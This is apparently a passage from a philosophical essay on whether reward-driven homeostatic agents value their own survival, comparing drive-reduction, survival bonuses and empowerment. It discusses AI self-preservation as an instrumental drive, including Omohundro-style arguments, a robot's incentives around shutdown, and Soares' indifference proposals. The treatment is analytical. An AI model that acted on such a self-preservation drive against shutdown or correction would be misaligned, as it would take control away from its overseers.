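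Bostrom (2012) argues more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends into the future has an instrumental reason to survive, because it can often further that goal by still being around. He notes that people often place some final value on their own survival. A designer could build an agent that places none, but it would still care about surviving under a fairly wide range of conditions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise argues that a system needs to preserve itself because it usually has to be working for its goal to be met.

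Bostrom adds that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. If its goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, a copy could take over. A drive-reduction agent can't delegate in this way, because its reward depends on its own internal state, which a copy's meals don't change.

If survival is only a means, though, the agent should give it up when dying would bring more reward. For the example animal at an energy of 20, with food always within reach and γ at 0.9, living on is worth 23.9, so it would do better to accept a single reward of 25 followed by death.

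The harder case is the satisfied agent, whose future rewards add up to less than zero. Omohundro's argument works for a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible. It doesn't work for one whose goal is to lose as few as possible, because switching that robot off guarantees that it loses no more games. A hungry animal is like the first robot because it can gain reward by relieving its hunger. At its setpoint it is like the second, because it can only try to limit its losses from there.

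Under drive-reduction reward, survival loses its value when its effects turn bad. This is consistent with survival being an instrumental value, since anything valued for its effects should lose its value in that case.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the general argument by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow finds that rational agents would still lean towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve their present desires. Such results are useful when nobody knows what an agent's goals will be. With drive-reduction reward we know the goal, so it is better to calculate what survival is worth than to rely on what is true of most goals.

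### Staying in range as what living consists in

On the constitutive answer, homeostasis and survival are too closely connected for either to be a means to the other. Ashby called quantities such as body temperature essential variables because an organism has to keep them within limits to stay alive. One could go further and say that staying alive consists in keeping them within limits. Yoshida does this in the 2016 paper on survival, which defines being alive as being in the viability zone.

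Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, come close to this view. They object that describing intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. In their view, an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as living organisms do. But they also say that an organism's survival relies on homeostasis, which could make homeostasis a means and survival the end, almost the reverse of the instrumental answer.

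Something can be valued neither as an end nor as a mere instrument. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor only for its effects. A constitutive means is also neither an end nor a mere instrument.

One difficulty is that survival depends only on staying inside the viability zone, while drive varies within the zone and doesn't jump at its edge. The example animal is just as alive at an energy of 5 as at 50, but its drive is 45 at the first level and zero at the second. If it takes the short path along the cliff to eat sooner, it accepts a higher chance of leaving the zone in return for less hunger inside it. An agent couldn't make that trade if low drive and staying alive were the same thing for it.

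A more serious objection is that a body can be destroyed while every variable it measures is at its setpoint. The animal that falls from a cliff at an energy of 50 is one example, and nitrogen asphyxiation is a real one. People's urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so someone who walks into a room full of nitrogen can pass out and die without feeling short of breath.

A defender can reply that the list of variables was too short. A fatal fall breaks bones and stops blood flow, and breathing pure nitrogen lowers the oxygen in the brain. If the list included every variable that matters to the body, no agent could die with all of them at their setpoints.

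The reply is right, but a complete list of variables isn't enough. Suppose the animal also has a variable for damage, with a setpoint of 0, and a fatal fall raises it to 4. If the animal falls at an energy of 50, it dies with a drive of 4, for a return of −4. Living on returns −6.7, so dying still gives the higher return. The damage has to add more than 6.7 to the drive before the animal has a reason to stay away from the edge.

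To repair this, a designer would have to add variables until the drive reflects every cause of death, then adjust their weights until no death is rewarding overall. Both steps require knowing what kills the agent, so the reply does rely on survival to define a complete list of variables. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, acknowledge that there is no established way to decide what a simulated agent's physiology should include.

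This may not be a fault, since evolution presumably selected the variables that animals monitor in a similar way. Animals that failed to monitor something deadly tended to leave fewer descendants. But the reason for choosing a variable isn't automatically part of what the agent values. A well-chosen drive can protect an agent's life even if the agent doesn't value survival, just as a thermostat can keep pipes from freezing by regulating only the air temperature.

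The constitutive answer therefore works best as an account of why designers choose, and evolution selects, particular drives. It fails as an account of the reward formula because the formula treats death as a drive frozen at its last value. A dead body at the setpoint therefore gets a perfect score forever, which couldn't happen if being alive were part of what the formula rewards.

### Wanting comfort only if alive

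The philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires, in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), suggests another answer. Conditional desires matter to us only if we are going to be alive. A summary of Williams by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, gives desires for food, shelter and sex as examples. Categorical desires are more like life projects, such as writing a great novel, and can give someone a reason to go on living.

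Williams imagined a person deciding whether to go on living. The wish to finish the novel helps them decide because it doesn't depend on the decision, whereas they will need dinner only if they decide to live. The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a woman has used an elixir to live for more than 300 years. She is bored and indifferent to everything, and finally refuses to take the elixir again. She presumably still gets hungry, but hunger gives her no reason to want another 300 years.

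Pomona College's course notes *Williams on immortality* explain the distinction by what would satisfy a desire. Some desires can be satisfied either by getting what one wants or by ceasing to want it. A meal would satisfy hunger, and so would a pill that removed the appetite. But a pill that removed the wish to write a novel wouldn't satisfy that wish, because there would still be no novel.

Williams was writing about people, so applying the distinction to reward functions is an interpretation. But drive reduction closely fits the description of a conditional desire. The reward depends on how much the drive falls, not on the cause, so Metoyer's agents could earn a lot of reward from a button that set their needs to zero. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem also fits, since it doesn't compare lives that end at the setpoint with deaths away from it.

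However, an agent that maximizes its return can't leave that question open, because it will compare the return from dying with the return from living. An agent that cared about low drive only if it was alive should have no preference between living and dying.

None of the usual ways for the program to handle death makes hunger a desire that is truly conditional on being alive. If the program freezes the drive at death, a starved animal's hunger counts against it forever, as if the need continued after death. This makes hunger more like one of Williams's categorical desires, although a meal is enough to satisfy it. If the program instead sets the dead animal's drive to zero, the need lapses at death, but the program rewards the animal for the lapse, so death works like the pill that removes the appetite.

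"Neither" is a poor description of an agent that maximizes drive-reduction reward, though it describes a drive well. Such an agent nearly always has a preference about whether to live, and that preference changes with its drive. To make the agent indifferent, a designer would need the constant adjustments that Soares and colleagues proposed for shutdown.

### Giving survival a score of its own

Finally, survival has terminal value when a designer puts it in the reward function. *Fractal AI* (2018) contains about the simplest possible example, a reward of 1 for any state in which the agent is alive and 0 for any state in which it is dead. This agent is rewarded for surviving even if survival leads to nothing else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes self-preservation that emerges because it helps with other goals from self-preservation that people intentionally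 give an AI. Its examples include well-intentioned people who simply want to interact with something more human-like.

Adding a death penalty or survival bonus to drive-reduction reward seems to do the same thing on a smaller scale. But someone who thinks homeostasis is the only end can reply that the designer has merely made death a very bad internal state. The table shows three such additions for the example animal at an energy of 50, with γ = 0.9. "Living on" assumes the normal feeding cycle and no later death.

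| What the designer adds | Return from dying now | Return from living on | Advantage of living | How one might describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 20 for dying | −20 | −6.7 | 13.3 | Dying is bad in itself |
| 20 units of extra drive in the dead state | −20 | −6.7 | 13.3 | Being dead is a very bad internal state |
| A bonus of 2 per step alive | 0 | +13.3 | 13.3 | Being alive is good in itself |

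The advantage of living is the same in each row. For a death at any later step, it is also the same whichever of the three additions is used. An agent that maximized its return would therefore make the same choices with any of them, whether the designer was thinking about survival or homeostasis.

All three additions still differ from plain drive reduction in that they make the reward for arriving at an energy of 50 depend on whether the animal arrives alive or dead. If something has terminal value when the reward function responds to it directly, then survival has terminal value in all three cases, even if we call death an internal state.

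The defender of homeostasis can still add "alive" to the list of internal variables. Ovalle and Lucas did something like this with an agent that played Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to keep flapping and steer between pipes. The agent received a signal of 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it wasn't. It got no reward for passing the pipes, and the signal was initially neither good nor bad.

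The agent's objective was to avoid surprising values of the signal. It estimated from recent observations how often the signal was 1, and the penalty for each new value was the negative log of that value's estimated probability. If the signal had been 1 on 95% of recent steps, another 1 would bring a penalty of about 0.05 and a 0 would bring one of about 3. Even before it had learned anything, the agent typically lasted between 19 and 62 steps, so it mostly observed 1s and came to prefer being present because it was used to it.

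Ovalle and Lucas call this part of the objective "instrumental value", as is standard in the theory they use. It is closer to terminal value in the sense used here, because the objective scores the signal itself. But nobody decided that presence was good, and the same objective would have favored absence if the agent had somehow mostly observed the value 0.

### Why behavior can't choose between the readings

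An agent's choices can show an observer at most how it ranks its options. The tests that would separate a desire for life from a desire for comfort work because the two goals rank some options differently. If two descriptions of an agent's values rank every policy in the same order, no experiment on its choices can distinguish them.

Keramati and Gutkin call reward-seeking and physiological stability "two sides of the same coin", but they still treat reward-seeking as a means to stability, as they did in 2011. Their proof supports only the first description. It shows that the two are equivalent, which doesn't make either one a means to the other. Someone could use the same proof to argue that animals regulate their bodies in order to collect reward. Keramati and Gutkin have good biological reasons for preferring their version, but those reasons don't come from the proof.

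The economic theorem behind Omohundro's argument has the same limitation. In Omohundro's summary, an agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. An agent with circular preferences between three cities, for example, would keep driving between them, wasting time and energy. Because the theorem covers only how the agent behaves, a utility function that reproduces its choices needn't show which things the agent values as ends.

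Descriptions that used to agree can sometimes give different results in new situations. Suppose the example animal is a robot that an engineer can restart three steps after it shuts down. The program treats shutdown as it used to treat death, except that the robot's rewards resume afterwards, so strictly speaking this is no longer death. With the penalty, the robot loses 20 by shutting down. With the extra drive, it loses 20 but gets 20 back when the engineer restarts it. Because the gain comes three steps later, it is worth about 14.6, which leaves a net loss of about 5.4. The losses differ because the penalty makes the event of dying bad, while the extra drive makes the time spent dead bad.

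The bonus, however, agrees with the extra drive even here. The robot misses bonuses of 2 on three steps, which with discounting also comes to 5.4. Keramati and Gutkin's algebra shows that the two always agree, because a reward for leaving a bad state differs only by a constant from a penalty for each step spent in it. For this agent, "life is good" and "death is a bad internal state" express the same preferences. An engineer could read the program to see which one the designer wrote, but would learn more about the designer than about what the agent would do.

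### Being an end and being valuable

Even if survival is an end in the reward function, it may not have any value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse the question of whether we value a thing as an end or as a means with the question of whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source. "Instrumental" belongs with the first question and "intrinsic" with the second, so they aren't opposites.

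*A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that, on the traditional view, valuing a thing for its own sake meant valuing it for properties it has in itself. Korsgaard and other critics held that something can have value as an end without having that value in itself. Langton illustrates the separation with a child who loves a worthless teddy bear for its own sake, and with penicillin, which was useful as a medicine long before anyone valued it as one.

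Korsgaard objects to the view that anything good only when it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. Some arguments about homeostatic agents contain the same confusion, because survival could be worth having only when the drive is low without being a means to low drive. Suppose a designer gives the example animal a reward of 1 for every step on which it is alive with an energy between 30 and 70, and 0 otherwise. Being alive in comfort is then the end. This reward gives the animal a reason to avoid the cliff when its energy is 50, which drive-reduction reward does not, but no reason to prolong a life of permanent hunger.

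*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds the question of whether a thing is of ultimate concern or contributes its value to something larger, and no term in a reward function settles it. A person might want another year of life for its own sake and still care about it ultimately for the sake of the person whose life it is.

It does matter for Man and Damasio's question about whose goals a machine has. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good is good for someone, primarily a human being or another animal. On her view, the good came into existence with life. She treats the claim that cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner as an analogy to being good for someone. A charged battery might be good for a cleaning robot in much the same way, with the owner being the one who benefits. If that is right, a survival bonus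 makes survival an end in the robot's reward function without making survival good for the robot.

### Survival without a reward for it

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that protects itself although it has no reward function. The agent has a simulated physiology and can enter a permanent death state if it fails to look after itself. It chooses goals by how much they would increase its empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next.

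*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that researchers developed empowerment while looking for a quantity that would help an organism survive without assigning a score to death itself. When actions have certain outcomes, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An animal that can reach eight different places within a fixed time has 3 bits of empowerment. A dead animal has only one possible future, so its empowerment is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. *Empowerment* (2013) treats losing all empowerment as equivalent to death and suggests that maximizing empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to dying.

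An agent like this handles the cliff much better than one with drive-reduction reward. Falling takes the animal from 3 bits to zero, whether it is hungry or at its setpoint. Hunger matters only because an animal that runs out of energy can't move.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, combine empowerment with a separate method for carrying out goals. In their example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst on the way. The method finds the policy that is most likely to complete a goal without breaking a constraint, such as staying hydrated:

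chance of success = chance of finishing safely now + chance of continuing safely × chance of success from the next state

If the short route takes 20 steps with a 1% risk of death on each, the badger has about an 82% chance of arriving. It would choose a safe route of 30 steps, since speed matters only between policies that are equally likely to succeed. Survival is purely instrumental in this equation, because nothing in it depends on whether the badger lives after delivering the honey. The badger's reason to go on living has to come from empowerment, which Ringstrom and Schrater use to justify the choice of goals.

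Whether this does without reward depends partly on how one defines reward. The equation above would give the same policies as an ordinary undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Reward is not necessary*, an online discussion of the 2022 paper, one participant points out that rejecting reward isn't the same as rejecting utility. Another replies that nobody can represent an agent that always seeks empowerment as one that maximizes some quantity over its lifetime. Either way, the agent still evaluates its possible futures by how much control it would have in them.

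Survival is arguably a constitutive means here, in a way it never quite was for drive reduction. Being alive is part of having control over the future, because a dead body has no options, even though it can be at its setpoint. The agent would still trade some life expectancy for more control. An animal that averaged over outcomes would accept up to a 25% risk of dying to move somewhere with 16 reachable places, or 4 bits. If it were trapped for good where nothing it did made any difference, its empowerment would be zero, the same as if it were dead. *Fractal AI* would classify that animal as already dead, because it counts an agent as alive only if the agent's choices affect what happens next.
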